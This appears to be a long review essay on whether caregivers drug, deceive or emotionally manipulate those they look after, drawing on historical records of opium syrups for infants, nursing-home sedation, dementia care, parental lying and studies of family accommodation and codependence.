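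Anna and Ben remove the same option, but they should behave differently if both payments are delayed, say €20 in a month or €30 in two. Neither option offers immediate cash, so someone who picks the €20 is probably not giving in to an impulse. Anna has little reason left to interfere, while Ben still thinks people should wait. In the experiment, architects kept removing impatient options when all the payments were delayed. They also didn't tend to remove the options they wished they could resist themselves. Ambuehl and his colleagues concluded that most of the interference came from ideals, as in Ben's case.

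Ben's motive should worry anyone who depends on a caregiver. If he is wrong about what is good for a chooser, he won't correct himself when he notices what the chooser prefers, because he regards that preference as the problem.

Ideals also explain how the same caregiver can refuse to drug someone and still be overbearing. Suppose a man believes that people should face death with a clear head. He would never secretly drug his dying mother to make her blissful. For the same reason, he may talk her doctors out of giving her the morphine she is asking for. A study that counted only secret drugging would record him as restrained and miss that he overruled her.

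### Telling people or stopping them

People interfere less when they can inform the other person. Bartling and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, asked members of the American public what to do about someone who was about to choose something they didn't want because they misunderstood the options. A large majority were willing to correct the mistake with information, but only a minority were willing to take the choice away. This was true whether or not the person was to blame for the misunderstanding.

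In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), the economist Max Grossmann varied how much choosers knew about their decision. When choosers were fully informed, architects intervened less than half as often. Most people seem to treat an informed choice as the other person's to make, much as Darwall thinks respect requires. This respect has limits, though, because the architects who projected their ideals can still take away one of two payment dates from people who understand both perfectly well.

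If these results carry over to caregiving, a competent friend who knows about a drug and refuses it is fairly safe, because most people would argue with the friend and then give up. A father with dementia is much less safe. His daughter can explain the pill every evening, but he will have forgotten by morning, so persuasion, the milder option most people prefer, isn't available to her. She has to let him go without the pill, press him to take it or hide it in his food, and she may be quite sure she is acting on his behalf.

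Secrecy also removes the protection for competent people. Nobody can inform a friend about a drug while secretly slipping it into their tea, so someone who would only ever inform or advise has ruled out secret drugging, however harmless the drug.

### From strangers to family

Most of the participants in these experiments were dealing with strangers, some of them fictitious. The stakes were a few mild shocks, some hours of company, a raffle or a modest payment, and no participant had spent years looking after the other person. Closeness could change the results in either direction. Batson and Shaw expect people to feel more empathy for those they are attached to. But a relative's suffering is also more upsetting and harder to get away from, and the upset participants in Batson's experiments were the ones who tried to escape the situation.

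In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson suggests that the empathic concern he studied in strangers comes from parents' care for their children, which people can extend to others and even to pets. If so, we should feel more tender towards those who resemble our children than towards those who resemble us. To test this, he and his colleagues had undergraduate women read a newspaper feature about student volunteers and the individuals they were helping. The women felt more for a child, a dog or a puppy in need than for a fellow student.

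Parents think ahead for a child, so they refuse sweets before dinner and usually set bedtime themselves. If concern for adults grows out of the same feelings, it may bring the same readiness to decide for them, as it does in parents who keep controlling their grown children. Helpers would then feel the most tenderness toward the people who seem most helpless, and also give them the least say.

This would explain why empathy can keep a caregiver from pleasing someone into harm and still not keep the caregiver from overruling them.

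The link between empathy and overruling is partly a guess, because the economists didn't try to make their choice architects feel more or less for the choosers. Someone could combine the two methods by asking half of the architects to imagine a particular chooser's feelings before deciding which payments to remove. If Batson's comparison with parents is right, those architects should interfere more when the chooser seems helpless. If imagining someone's feelings mainly makes people take that person's wishes seriously, the architects should interfere less, especially when the chooser has explained why they need the money today.

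## Records of caregivers who drug or deceive those in their care

If Batson's comparison with parents is right, people most readily overrule those who seem helpless. The claim that caregivers rarely drug or manipulate the people they love would therefore be most likely to fail for babies, people with dementia and the dying, who can't easily object to a drug or see through a lie.

### Opium for crying babies

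*The Fatal Effect of Godfrey's Cordial* (North Marston History, 2021) reprints a newspaper account of a February 1847 inquest in the English village of North Marston into the death of Thomas Walker, who was eleven weeks old. To stop him crying, his mother had given him a brew of poppy heads and two teaspoons of Godfrey's Cordial, a sweet syrup containing opium. He grew thin and ill, and one morning he was dead at her side. The evidence was that his parents had otherwise treated him "very kindly", and the verdict was natural death.

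Caregivers gave babies poppy extract for more than 3,000 years. *Lethal Lullabies* (Obladen, 2015) lists crying, suspected pain and diarrhea among their reasons, and notes that the respected physicians Galen and Avicenna recommended opium for infants who didn't sleep. Wet nurses and paid caregivers in foundling hospitals used a lot of it. The apothecary John Quincy, whose book first appeared in 1718, complained that nurses gave children an opiate "more for their own Ease than anything else" (quoted in Hudson, *The poor child's nurse*).

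By the 1840s an ounce of laudanum, which is opium dissolved in alcohol, cost about as much as a pint of beer. The Victorian Web repeats one account in which five out of six working-class families in Manchester used opium habitually, though not necessarily for their children. One Manchester druggist admitted to selling half a gallon of Godfrey's Cordial a week and up to six gallons of a generic version called "quietness". Six and a half gallons a week would be enough to give more than 800 babies a teaspoonful every day.

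American parents used Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup. M'Nutt (1872), in *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*, cites an analysis that found nearly a grain (65 milligrams) of morphine and other opium alkaloids in each ounce. According to *Poisoning Children* (1885), "almost every mother" forty years earlier thought her child needed an opiate to sleep. Much of this evidence comes from doctors campaigning against the drugs, who may have exaggerated. But the coroner's verdict on Thomas Walker suggests that official counts of the deaths were too low.

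### What the parents wanted

Some parents gave drugs to treat pain. *Notes on a Case of Poisoning from Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* (Hirsh, 1885) describes a boy of twenty months who had colic after eating unpeeled apple. A friend persuaded his mother to buy the syrup. She gave him half a teaspoon at four in the afternoon, another at eight, and two more before six the next morning, when he was still crying. He then fell into a stupor, which alarmed her.

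Others needed to work. Hudson retells the story of Mary Cotton, a 20-year-old lace worker who tried many times to stop giving her baby Godfrey's Cordial. But unless she drugged the baby, she couldn't keep the badly paid job she needed to buy food for the family.

Many parents didn't know what they were giving. A later book chapter, also called *Lethal lullabies*, describes opium's danger to infants as common knowledge, but the syrup makers used pictures of contented families to hide the opium. When M'Nutt asked a mother whether her baby, who had hardly moved for days, had taken opium, she said the child had taken nothing but soothing syrup. Forbidden Vancouver describes a Vancouver inquest into a baby's death at which the father, William Duncan, told the jury he would not have used a colic remedy had he known it contained opium. He had a strong motive to say so, but there is no sign that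 he was lying.

These parents gave opium when a baby cried or when they needed the baby to stay quiet. None of them seems to have wanted the baby to feel bliss, although opium can produce it. A caregiver trying to maximize a baby's perceived mood would also have drugged contented babies to make them happier. The makers of a syrup sold in Quebec told parents to give a teaspoonful every hour until the child was quiet, according to *Death in Soothing Syrup*, an 1890 report. A coroner there linked the syrup to six infants' deaths.

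But someone who judged a baby's mood only by its crying would also seek quiet. Thomas Walker's mother may have believed he was comfortable because he had stopped crying. Babies also cry to be fed, and Thomas was emaciated when he died.

### Habit, and what ended it

Shard theory predicts that a caregiver who gets relief from sedating someone will do it more readily the next time. *The Opium Curse and a Prevention* describes a doctor's visit to a sick two-year-old in 1894. The doctor questioned the mother and learned that full doses of an opiate had no effect on the child because she was already giving the child morphine. She had started it for crying spells, without any doctor's advice, and now gave a third of a grain, about seven times a normal dose.

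The size of the dose shows more about the child's tolerance than about the caregiver. Bodies get used to opium, and the dosing directions quoted in *On the Effects of Opium on the Infant Subject* already warned that habit could rapidly increase how much a child could bear. She would have needed more morphine each month to keep the child as quiet, even if her willingness to give it never changed. She was still giving it long after the first crying spells, which fits shard theory better than the size of the dose does.

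Mary Cotton comes closer to what the theory predicts, since she kept drugging her baby after deciding that she shouldn't. But she had wages at stake, and a baby used to opium becomes miserable without it. Either could have led her to continue without any change in what she valued.

The law did little to stop the syrups for most of the century. Parliament considered a bill in 1857 to classify opium as a poison, but chemists lobbied successfully against it. The Pharmacy Act of 1868 allowed only registered chemists to sell opium preparations, and Historic UK's *Opium in Victorian Britain* calls it largely ineffective because chemists could sell as much as they liked. The makers of Mrs. Winslow's did not remove the morphine until 1909 in Britain and 1915 in the United States. Bangor Daily News' *This baby killer drug was invented in Maine* (2019) reports that the American Medical Association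 put the syrup on a list of "baby killers" in 1911.

*The Opium of the Children* (Chepaitis, 1985) finds that opium's popularity with British parents had waned by the 1890s, and credits public education, repeated investigations, and better living and working conditions. Many parents therefore stopped using the drug while they could still buy it at any chemist's, which suggests that caregivers are held back by more than lack of means. But mothers who no longer worked fourteen hours a day also had less need to keep their babies quiet.

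Imran and Uppal (1979) reported that people in Pakistan's North-West Frontier Province still used opium to sedate infants. Of the infants who reached hospital with an overdose, 40% died despite emergency treatment.

### Antipsychotics in nursing homes

Antipsychotics treat conditions such as schizophrenia, and they also make agitated people calmer or drowsier. Critics call them "chemical restraints" when staff use them to control behavior. In 2018, Human Rights Watch estimated that US nursing homes gave antipsychotics every week to more than 179,000 people who had no diagnosis that justified them, or roughly one in seven of the about 1.3 million residents at the time. Most were older people with dementia, for whom the drugs are associated with nearly twice the risk of death.

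The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, reported that the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics fell from about 24% at the end of 2011 to under 15% ten years later. But the agency leaves out residents diagnosed with schizophrenia, so a home can lower its reported rate by giving residents that diagnosis while keeping them on the drugs. In 2023 the agency began auditing homes for false diagnoses.

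In *Why Are Nursing Homes Drugging Dementia Patients Without Their Consent* (2018), a Human Rights Watch researcher who interviewed more than 300 people says staff use the drugs because they mistakenly believe the drugs help, don't know the dangers and are poorly trained, but thinks the most important reason may be that homes have too few staff. Gifford, who spoke for the homes in an Associated Press story (2018), answered that a sedated resident needs more staff, because the resident can do less alone. That is true if staff do everything the resident needs, but Laurel Cline, whose 88-year-old mother had dementia, told the same reporter that staff at three homes had sometimes left her mother in a wheelchair for hours after giving her antipsychotics.

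According to *They Want Docile*, the full report by Human Rights Watch, Cline visited her mother twice a day and had to persuade the home to stop the drugs. Staff had told her a few times that her mother would have to leave if she came off the drugs. Cline wanted her mother awake, but the paid caregivers wanted quiet.

These cases are weak evidence that love, unlike wages, protects people from sedation. Cline went home after each visit, while the staff had to manage her mother and everyone else on the corridor all night. Thomas Walker's mother presumably loved him, but she had no night shift to hand him over to. Families who were glad of the drugs also had less reason to talk to a human rights organization.

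### Medicine hidden in food

The residents in these homes could often see that they were taking a pill, even if nobody had explained it. Some caregivers hide the drug. In a study published in 2005, Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal surveyed Norwegian nursing homes and found that over seven days, staff had concealed medicine in the food or drink of 11% of patients in ordinary units and 17% in special units for dementia. Staff did this routinely but recorded it in the patient's notes in only 40% of cases.

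This is secret drugging, and it happens to more than one patient in ten, which is not rare. But the hidden medicine could be a heart pill or a sedative, and staff often hide it because the patient no longer understands what it is for and spits it out. They usually aim to give the patient treatment that a doctor has prescribed. Critics reply that a patient who spits out a pill may be refusing it, and that someone should at least check with the family and the doctor before staff hide it in food.

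Staff may not have recorded the practice because they thought it too ordinary to mention, or because they expected someone to object. If they expected objections, their wish for approval made them more discreet but did not stop them.

Nobody has comparable figures for families who look after a parent at home, because a son who crushes a tablet into his father's soup has no chart to record it in.

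### Lies parents tell

Parents deceive their children far more often than they drug them. Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013), in *Instrumental Lying by Parents in the U.S. and China*, gave 114 American and 85 Chinese parents a list of lies and asked which they had told. Most had told at least one lie to get a child to behave in some way, including 84% of the Americans and 98% of the Chinese. The most common such lie in both countries was a false threat to leave the child behind. Parents also lied to make children feel good, for example by praising terrible piano playing.

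| Purpose of the lie | US parents who had told one | Chinese parents who had told one |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the child to eat, or to stop | 63% | 91% |
| Getting the child to leave or stay somewhere | 72% | 87% |
| Stopping misbehavior | 46% | 80% |
| Not spending money | 60% | 78% |
| Making the child feel good | 67% | 71% |

Lies told for obedience look much more common than kind ones in the totals of 84% and 98%, partly because the list had sixteen lies for obedience and only four kind ones. The table has four examples for each purpose, and on that basis American parents told kind lies about as often as the others, but in China kind lies were the least common.

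Few of these parents thought lying to children was fine. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), the average rating for lies told to control behavior was 2.0 in the United States and 2.3 in China. "When a parent is going nuts, they will do whatever it takes," one American explained. Parents told lies they disapproved of when they were tired and the child wouldn't get into the car.

*Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reviews a survey in which 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said their parents had lied often. The review links more parental lying to poorer adjustment and more lying in children, although difficult children might drive their parents to lie more. Setoh and colleagues also warn that parents may not remember or admit why they lied. For example, a mother who tells her son that his dead hamster has gone to live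 on a farm may be sparing his feelings or avoiding his tears before work.

### Compassion makes people lie more

Experimenters can vary the motive directly. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017), in *Lying Because We Care*, had 396 students privately rate a poor essay by another student. Half then read a message from the writer about a cousin's death, and the rest read one about grocery shopping. Everyone then rated the essay again, knowing that the writer would see the new rating. The experimenters told them that their feedback would help the writer improve the essay before entering it in a contest for a small prize.

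Students who had read about the death inflated their ratings by 5.4 points out of 100, compared with 2.1 points for the others. They did so partly because they cared more about not hurting the writer, though they cared just as much as the others about being honest and helping the writer improve.

In the hint experiment by Sibicky and colleagues, imagining someone's feelings made people hold back help that would do harm later, whereas here compassion made people hold back criticism that would have been useful later. The results may differ because later harm was the only drawback mentioned in the hint experiment, while honest feedback would hurt a grieving person right away and might help them win a small prize at the end of the term. Compassion seems to make people attend to the most vivid harm, and caregivers usually see a patient's distress tonight much more vividly than next year's side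 effects.

The lies were small, though. The compassionate students raised their average rating from about 25 to about 30, so the writer still learned that the essay was bad. This is much milder than putting someone in a happy illusion.

In another experiment, participants judged which side of a square had more dots, and could earn more money by answering wrongly. Compassion increased clear lies from 58% to 64% of opportunities when the money went to a malaria charity, but made no significant difference when participants kept the money.

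People often approve of kind lies, so the wish for approval, which Byrnes expects to restrain sympathy, may do little to prevent them. Levine and Schweitzer (2014) found in *Are Liars Ethical?* that others judged people who lied to help someone as more moral. A student who inflates a rating can therefore enjoy both the writer's relief and the thought of being kind, with little to restrain either pleasure. Lupoli and colleagues tested only strangers, and they suspect the effect would be stronger between friends.

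### Lying to people with dementia

A woman with dementia asks every afternoon when her husband will be home. He died nine years ago. If her daughter tells her, the mother grieves as if hearing it for the first time, and by the next afternoon she has forgotten. Most caregivers in this position eventually say he is at work. When Ian James and colleagues surveyed care staff in England in 2006, nearly all said they had lied to residents.

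Defenders call this therapeutic lying. They argue that honesty is valuable mainly because it lets people understand their lives and act accordingly. The widow can do neither with a fact she can't retain, they say, so the truth only causes her pain. People with dementia interviewed for a small 2011 study by Day and colleagues thought lies could be acceptable if they were in the person's best interests.

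The psychologist Tom Kitwood, who did much to change dementia care in Britain, listed deceiving patients to manage them among the ways care homes damage people. Critics in this tradition point out that memory in dementia comes and goes. The widow may later remember the funeral, realize that her daughter has been lying to her, and have nobody left to trust. They also argue that caregivers rarely have to choose between lying and telling her that her husband is dead. The daughter could instead say, "You're missing him. What was he like when you met?"

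That reply is often better than either, but it takes patience and twenty minutes, and it won't work every day. The critics' argument is strongest against lies that serve the caregiver. Telling the widow that her husband is at work spares her grief, while telling her that the doctor has ordered everyone to bed at seven gives the staff an early evening. Both lies may calm her equally, so a caregiver can't tell from her reaction alone whom a lie serves.

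### A request for happiness, and sleep for the dying

Almost all the caregivers described so far wanted quiet, obedience or relief. Synofzik's patient in Tübingen is one of the few people on record who asked a caregiver for pleasure that the caregiver could supply by turning a dial. After refusing him, Synofzik and two colleagues wrote a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" Nautilus describes its main question as whether the doctor or the patient should set the level.

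Synofzik and his colleagues found no convincing objection in principle to using the electrodes to make people happier than normal. They opposed it because it lacked evidence of any benefit, risked serious harm and was expensive. Those reasons would no longer apply if the treatment became safe, cheap and clearly beneficial, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether people think artificial happiness is worth having.

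Doctors will go much further to end suffering. When a dying patient has pain, breathlessness or delirium that nothing else relieves, they may lower the patient's consciousness with drugs and keep it low until death. Dutch doctors reported doing this before about 18% of deaths in 2015, up from 8% in 2005. They may have become more willing to do it as it grew familiar, but the country also issued its first national guideline in those years, and patients may have asked for it more often.

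In 2004, Tatsuya Morita and colleagues surveyed bereaved Japanese families whose relatives doctors had sedated. Of these families, 78% were satisfied with the treatment, but a quarter were very distressed. They had also lost their last chance to talk with the patient. A relative who cared only about how much the patient seemed to suffer should have felt only relief once the patient lay still.

Both main accounts can explain why a wife would agree to sedation for her dying husband but not for a grieving friend. Her husband can no longer enjoy a conversation or finish anything he has started, so most of the learned concerns that would count against the drug no longer apply. Nobody has to lie to him, because he or his family can consent. The doctors, nurses and neighbors all approve.

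### How the cases fit the two accounts

| Case | What caregivers mainly sought | Who mainly benefited | Family or paid | Did use feed on itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing syrups | Quiet, sometimes relief from pain | The caregiver | Both | Perhaps, but tolerance and work also explain it |
| Antipsychotics in dementia | Quiet and safety | The nursing home | Paid | Unknown |
| Hidden medicine | Treatment | The patient, if the medicine was needed | Paid, where anyone has counted | It became routine |
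| Parents' lies | Obedience, sometimes a happier child | Both | Family | Unknown |
| Lies in dementia care | Relief from distress, cooperation | Both | Both | Unknown |
| Brain stimulation | Pleasure, at the patient's request | Nobody, since the doctor refused | Paid | No |
| Sedation of the dying | Relief from suffering | The patient | Paid, with the family's agreement | Perhaps, among doctors |

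Caregivers have often drugged and deceived people in their care, so "rarely" is wrong as a general claim. It could still be right about drugging people into bliss, which hardly appears in these records. Lack of means doesn't fully explain why. When laudanum cost no more than beer, anyone in Manchester could have secretly given it to an unhappy husband every evening. But such cases may have gone unrecorded, because a baby's death might lead to an inquest and a husband's unusual cheerfulness would not.

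The soothing syrups fit both shard theory and Byrnes's account, since both predict little restraint where drugging is normal. Mary Cotton's case is slightly better evidence for learned values, because she kept trying to stop drugging babies in a city trade where it was common. If she had wanted only her neighbors' approval, she would have had little reason to struggle. But she may have been imagining what a doctor would think of her.

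The kind lies fit Byrnes's account better, since students who felt more sympathy lied more when approval gave them little reason not to. Shard theory can account for these lies by assuming that the students' wish not to hurt someone outweighed their wish to be honest, but it gave no reason to expect this in advance.

Both accounts have trouble explaining the parents who told lies they disapproved of, since neither a learned concern for honesty nor the thought of other people's disapproval stopped them. Either motive may still have prevented many more lies, which wouldn't appear in a survey of the lies people have told.

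Nearly all the motives here are also guesses. A nurse who sedates a shouting man at night may want to relieve his suffering, let the other patients sleep, and get some rest herself, and she may not know which of these motives moved her. Researchers could study what caregivers do when these motives would lead to different actions, for example whether they reduce a sedative once a patient is calm but too drowsy to recognize visitors. To estimate how often people are secretly drugged at home, hospitals could test stored blood samples from older patients for sedatives that no doctor had prescribed. Some patients who tested positive would have taken a spouse's pills themselves, but the total would still give an upper limit on how many had been drugged shortly before they arrived.

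## Studies of emotional manipulation and codependence in close relationships

Few people have a sedative available when someone they love is upset, but nearly everyone can reassure, give in, sulk or withhold a kind word. These methods are free and legal, and other people rarely condemn them. If caregivers don't secretly drug people mainly because they lack the means or fear punishment, we should expect them to use milder methods all the time.

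A mother might lie down every night beside her ten-year-old daughter, who is afraid to sleep alone. She may want to end the girl's fear, or to stop feeling terrible herself when she hears her crying. She may also want her daughter's affection and worry about losing it if she says no. An observer would see the same behavior in each case.

### Affection with conditions

The psychologist Brian Barber distinguished two ways parents control children. In behavioral control, parents set rules, such as a curfew, and supervise. In psychological control, they work on the child's feelings through guilt, shame or coldness. According to *Parent–Child Relationships, Parental Control, and Adolescent Mental Health*, behavioral control can reduce problem behavior, while adolescents whose parents use psychological control tend to be more depressed.

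Researchers usually measure psychological control with questionnaires. *The Development of Maternal Psychological Control in Early Adolescence* used Barber's eight-item scale, on which children and mothers rated statements such as "My parent brings up past mistakes when she criticizes me" from 1 to 3. Another questionnaire, in *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support*, covers whether parents tell children to feel guilty for not meeting expectations. Embarrassing a child, dismissing her feelings and making her feel guilty all raise the score, although only some of these behaviors are manipulation. *Parental psychological control and adolescent social problems* notes that it is often unclear which of these components matter.

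In 2004, Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Edward Deci studied a narrower idea, conditional regard. Parents who show it give more affection when a child meets their expectations, or less when the child falls short. Students who remembered their parents doing this tended to do what the parents had wanted, but they felt pressured and resented their parents.

In *Parental conditional regard*, Haines and Schutte (2022) combined the results of earlier studies. They found that withdrawing affection was more strongly linked to depressive symptoms, while giving extra affection for success was more strongly linked to "introjected" motivation, which means doing something to avoid guilt or feel worthy rather than because one sees the point of it.

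*They always disfavor me!* (Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 201 pairs of siblings in Germany, most of them teenagers, about their mothers' conditional regard. The siblings rated statements about their mothers from 1 (not true at all) to 7 (exactly true). The average rating was about 1.8 for losing affection over schoolwork, 2.9 for gaining affection over schoolwork, and 2.5 for losing affection after showing anger. The typical teenager therefore mostly disagreed with these statements.

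Siblings' ratings of the same mother also agreed only weakly, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Mothers may treat their children differently, or one child may hear a threat in a remark that another ignores. Teenagers who reported more conditional regard also reported more rivalry with their sibling, but the same teenager answered both sets of questions, and an unhappy one might answer both more negatively.

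Parents who use affection this way may want their child to do well, but their own pride can also be at stake. *The Process Linking Child-Invested Contingent Self-Esteem and Conditional Regard* (Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues, 2022) describes parents whose self-esteem depends on their child's achievements and who tend to become colder after the child fails at school. A father like this might feel humiliated by a bad grade, picture what the other parents will think, and barely speak to his son at dinner. His wish for approval would be a cause of the manipulation.

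### Guilt between partners

Adults use guilt on each other too. In 2014, the psychologist Nickola Overall and colleagues reported that people who worried a lot about rejection were more hurt by conflict with their partners, and exaggerated their hurt in ways that made their partners feel guilty. A partner's guilt helped these people keep a positive view of the relationship, but the partners became less satisfied.

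This manipulation uses a partner's sympathy to get affection, but it doesn't require a plan to deceive. A man whose girlfriend forgets his birthday really is hurt. If she apologizes more warmly when he mopes for a second day, he may mope for longer next time without deciding to.

We can't tell from this research how often partners manipulate each other emotionally. People who exaggerate their feelings may not notice it, and their partners may accuse them of exaggerating when they are simply upset.

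### Removing whatever frightens the child

Clinicians call it family accommodation when relatives change their own behavior to spare an anxious child distress. Parents speak for a shy child, answer the same worried question repeatedly, or keep a frightened child home from school. *Family Accommodation and Separation Anxiety* gives examples such as staying for a child's entire birthday party and never leaving the child with a babysitter.

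Nearly all parents of anxious children accommodate the anxiety, meaning they change their own behavior to relieve the child's distress. *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* (Alcan, Anderson and Lebowitz, 2021) cites studies in which 95% to 100% of mothers did so frequently. In one study that asked both parents, 97% of mothers and 88% of fathers reported at least one form of accommodation. These families were mostly seeking treatment. In an ordinary sample of four-year-olds, mothers' accommodation averaged only 0.8 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (daily).

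In *Child-Report of Family Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders*, Lebowitz, Scharfstein and Jones (2015) asked 50 children with anxiety disorders about their parents' accommodation. The children agreed that it made them less anxious and did not agree that their parents should do less of it. When mothers refuse to accommodate, their children often become angry and more distressed. A parent who accommodates is therefore not deceiving or overruling the child, as a parent who secretly drugged her would be.

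Like drugging, letting a child avoid something frightening suppresses the signs of distress that the parent sees. The crying stops within minutes and the parent feels better, but the child learns nothing about coping with the fear. One parent consulted for *Intervention for school anxiety and absenteeism in children (ISAAC)* recalled, "we thought if she was comfortable she would chill out." Instead, her daughter gave up one activity after another.

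Keeping a boy home from school can make each morning calmer but the year worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that school causes him 10 units of distress on the first day, and each day he attends reduces the next day's distress by a fifth. Staying home causes only 2 units a day, from dreading the next day, but leaves his fear of school unchanged. If he attends every day, school is harder than home for the first eight days and easier from the ninth.

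If he goes every day, his total distress never exceeds 50 units. If he stays home, it reaches 50 on the 25th day and 360 by the end of a 180-day school year. A parent who knew these numbers and wanted to minimize his distress over the year would send him to school, but one who judges by how he seems each morning compares 10 units with 2, keeps him home, and faces the same comparison the next day.

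Real children may not get used to school this steadily, and some have good reasons to fear it, such as a bully. But there is some evidence for the general pattern. Aaron, Conran and Kiel (2026), in *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety*, followed 138 children from age four to five. Those whose mothers accommodated more at four tended to be more anxious at five, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier anxiety. The link was strongest among children who had been unusually shy in mildly unfamiliar situations, such as a stranger asking them questions.

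However, the same mothers reported both the accommodation and the anxiety, and a mother who notices every sign of fear might report more of each. Aaron and her colleagues also accept that the children's early anxiety may have led their mothers to accommodate it. *Helping or controlling?*, a 2026 case study of a mother and daughter, notes that surveys taken at a single time can't show whether parenting affects symptoms or the reverse. Following children for a year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

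### Treating only the parents

Researchers can learn more from an experiment that changes what parents do. In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. Sixty children had cognitive behavioral therapy, the best-established talking treatment, while their parents had no treatment. For the other 64 children, a therapist saw only the parents.

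The parents' program, SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), consisted of 12 weekly one-hour sessions, according to NIH's *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019). Parents chose which accommodations to reduce, planned how to do it, and prepared for the child's reaction. They also learned to tell the child that the fear was real and that they were confident the child could cope. A mother who has been sleeping in her son's room might tell him this in the afternoon and then sleep in her own bed that night.

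| | Parents treated (SPACE) | Child treated |
|---|---|---|
| No longer had an anxiety disorder | About 60% | About 60% |
| Improved significantly | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Family accommodation | Fell more | Fell |

These recovery figures come from Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020). The children's assessors didn't know which treatment each family had received, so this evidence is much better than a mother's own report. Lebowitz and his colleagues designed the trial to test whether SPACE was worse than therapy by more than a margin set on statistical and clinical grounds, and it was not. SPACE's higher figure for improvement doesn't establish that it was better than therapy.

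Parents can therefore help an anxious child recover by doing less of what calms the child immediately, but we can't attribute the recovery to this alone. Every family got some treatment, so we don't know how many children would have recovered without any. SPACE also taught parents to express confidence, which might help even if they accommodated as much as before. Veeva's *Parent-based treatment for adolescent anxiety* describes a trial that should be more informative, because it compares SPACE with another program for parents.

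Parents in the trial's SPACE group could still get an easy evening by giving in, just as easily as before, but they gave in less. If caregivers avoided such shortcuts only because they lacked the means, learning about the long-term harm would have made no difference. The parents seem to have wanted their children both to be calm that evening and to cope with life. Byrnes could reply that the parents also met every week with a therapist who would be pleased to hear they had held firm.

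### Whose distress the parent is ending

Kerns, Pincus and colleagues, in *Maternal emotion regulation during child distress, child anxiety accommodation*, suspected that anxious mothers accommodate their children's anxiety partly to calm themselves. They played 45 mothers a recording of a five-year-old crying and pleading for their mother at bedtime. Each mother imagined the child was hers and pressed a key when she would have gone back in to the child. On average they waited about two minutes. One pressed it within three seconds, and others waited the full seven minutes.

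The recording upset nearly everyone. Mothers who tried more ways of managing their feelings, such as distracting themselves or hiding their reaction, became more upset and reported accommodating their own children more often. Kerns and her colleagues infer that these mothers calm the child when they can't calm themselves.

However, how soon a mother pressed the key was not clearly related to her anxiety, her child's anxiety or how often she said she accommodated at home. The key press was the experiment's only observation of a mother deciding to give in, and the result didn't fit the theory. But a recording of a stranger's child may be too different from home to test the theory properly.

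*Parent and Child Emotion and Distress Responses Associated with Parental Accommodation* (O'Connor, Holly and colleagues, 2020) found no link between accommodation and parents' distress or their ability to manage emotions. The study included 64 anxious young people, their mothers and 41 of their fathers. Parents accommodated more when they thought the child's symptoms were worse, which suggests that they respond mainly to the child's fear. A parent's general distress may also be a poor guide to how the parent feels at bedtime with a screaming child.

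There is better evidence that some parents fear for the relationship. According to *The role of parental beliefs about anxiety and attachment*, parents who felt secure in their close relationships accommodated their child's anxiety more if they thought anxiety was harmful, while less secure parents accommodated it a lot whatever they believed. The study recommends talking to the most anxiously attached parents about how treatment affects their relationship with the child. A therapist can explain to a father that fear isn't dangerous, but that won't help much if he gives in because he can't bear his son being angry with him.

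Giving in doesn't seem to make parents feel better in the long run. In *Tele-SPACE*, a 2025 study, 50 mothers took the program in online groups. By the end they accommodated less, and their own anxiety and depression had fallen along with their children's anxiety. The study had no comparison group, so time or the company of other mothers could explain these changes. But it suggests that even a parent who wanted only to feel better would have reason to stop giving in, if they could plan several months ahead.

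### Codependence and the partners of drinkers

The concept of codependence began in the treatment of alcoholism. Counselors noticed that some wives of alcoholic men organized their lives around the drinking, and that their help could make it easier for the men to keep drinking. A wife might pay her husband's debts, put him to bed, and tell his employer he had the flu. Self-help books and groups then extended the term to many other relationships. The concept remains disputed and is not a recognized diagnosis.

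Several questionnaires are meant to measure codependence. The Composite Codependency Scale has 19 statements about self-sacrifice, controlling other people and suppressing one's feelings. *How do psychological characteristics of family members affected by substance use* gives as an example "I feel that without my effort and attention, everything would fall apart." A woman whose husband spends his wages on alcohol may agree with this because it is true. None of the three themes covers whether her help keeps him drinking, even though the concept was created to describe such help.

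*Prevalence and Associated Factors of Codependency Among Wives of Alcohol Users* (Prabhu, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, most of them from India. Estimates of how many wives were codependent ranged from 25% to 98%. Differences in method probably explain much of this range, since real differences between groups of women could hardly be so large. The studies used different questionnaires and cutoffs, and many recruited whichever wives were easiest to reach, often at clinics treating their husbands.

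Studies with a comparison group are more useful. In an Indian study in the review, 30 wives of alcohol-dependent men averaged 55.6 on a codependency scale, and 30 other wives averaged 47.0. In an Iranian study, wives of addicted men averaged 55.7 and other wives 51.0. The differences are real but modest. Another group of Indian women married to alcohol-dependent men averaged 49.8 on the same scale, slightly lower than the Iranian women whose husbands had no addiction.

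Prabhu and her colleagues report criticism that the concept of codependence is vague and treats caring, especially by women, as an illness. Where a wife is expected to endure and has no income of her own, looking after a drunk husband may be the safest thing she can do. The wives in these studies were often depressed, but living with an alcoholic can make anyone depressed, and nearly all the studies questioned them only once.

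The more specific claim, that some help makes drinking easier, has more support than the claim about personality. In a 2004 study, Robert Rotunda and colleagues asked 42 couples in treatment for alcohol dependence about particular acts, which researchers can count without judging the partner's personality. Many partners had taken over the drinker's chores, lied or made excuses to cover for the drinker, or drunk with them.

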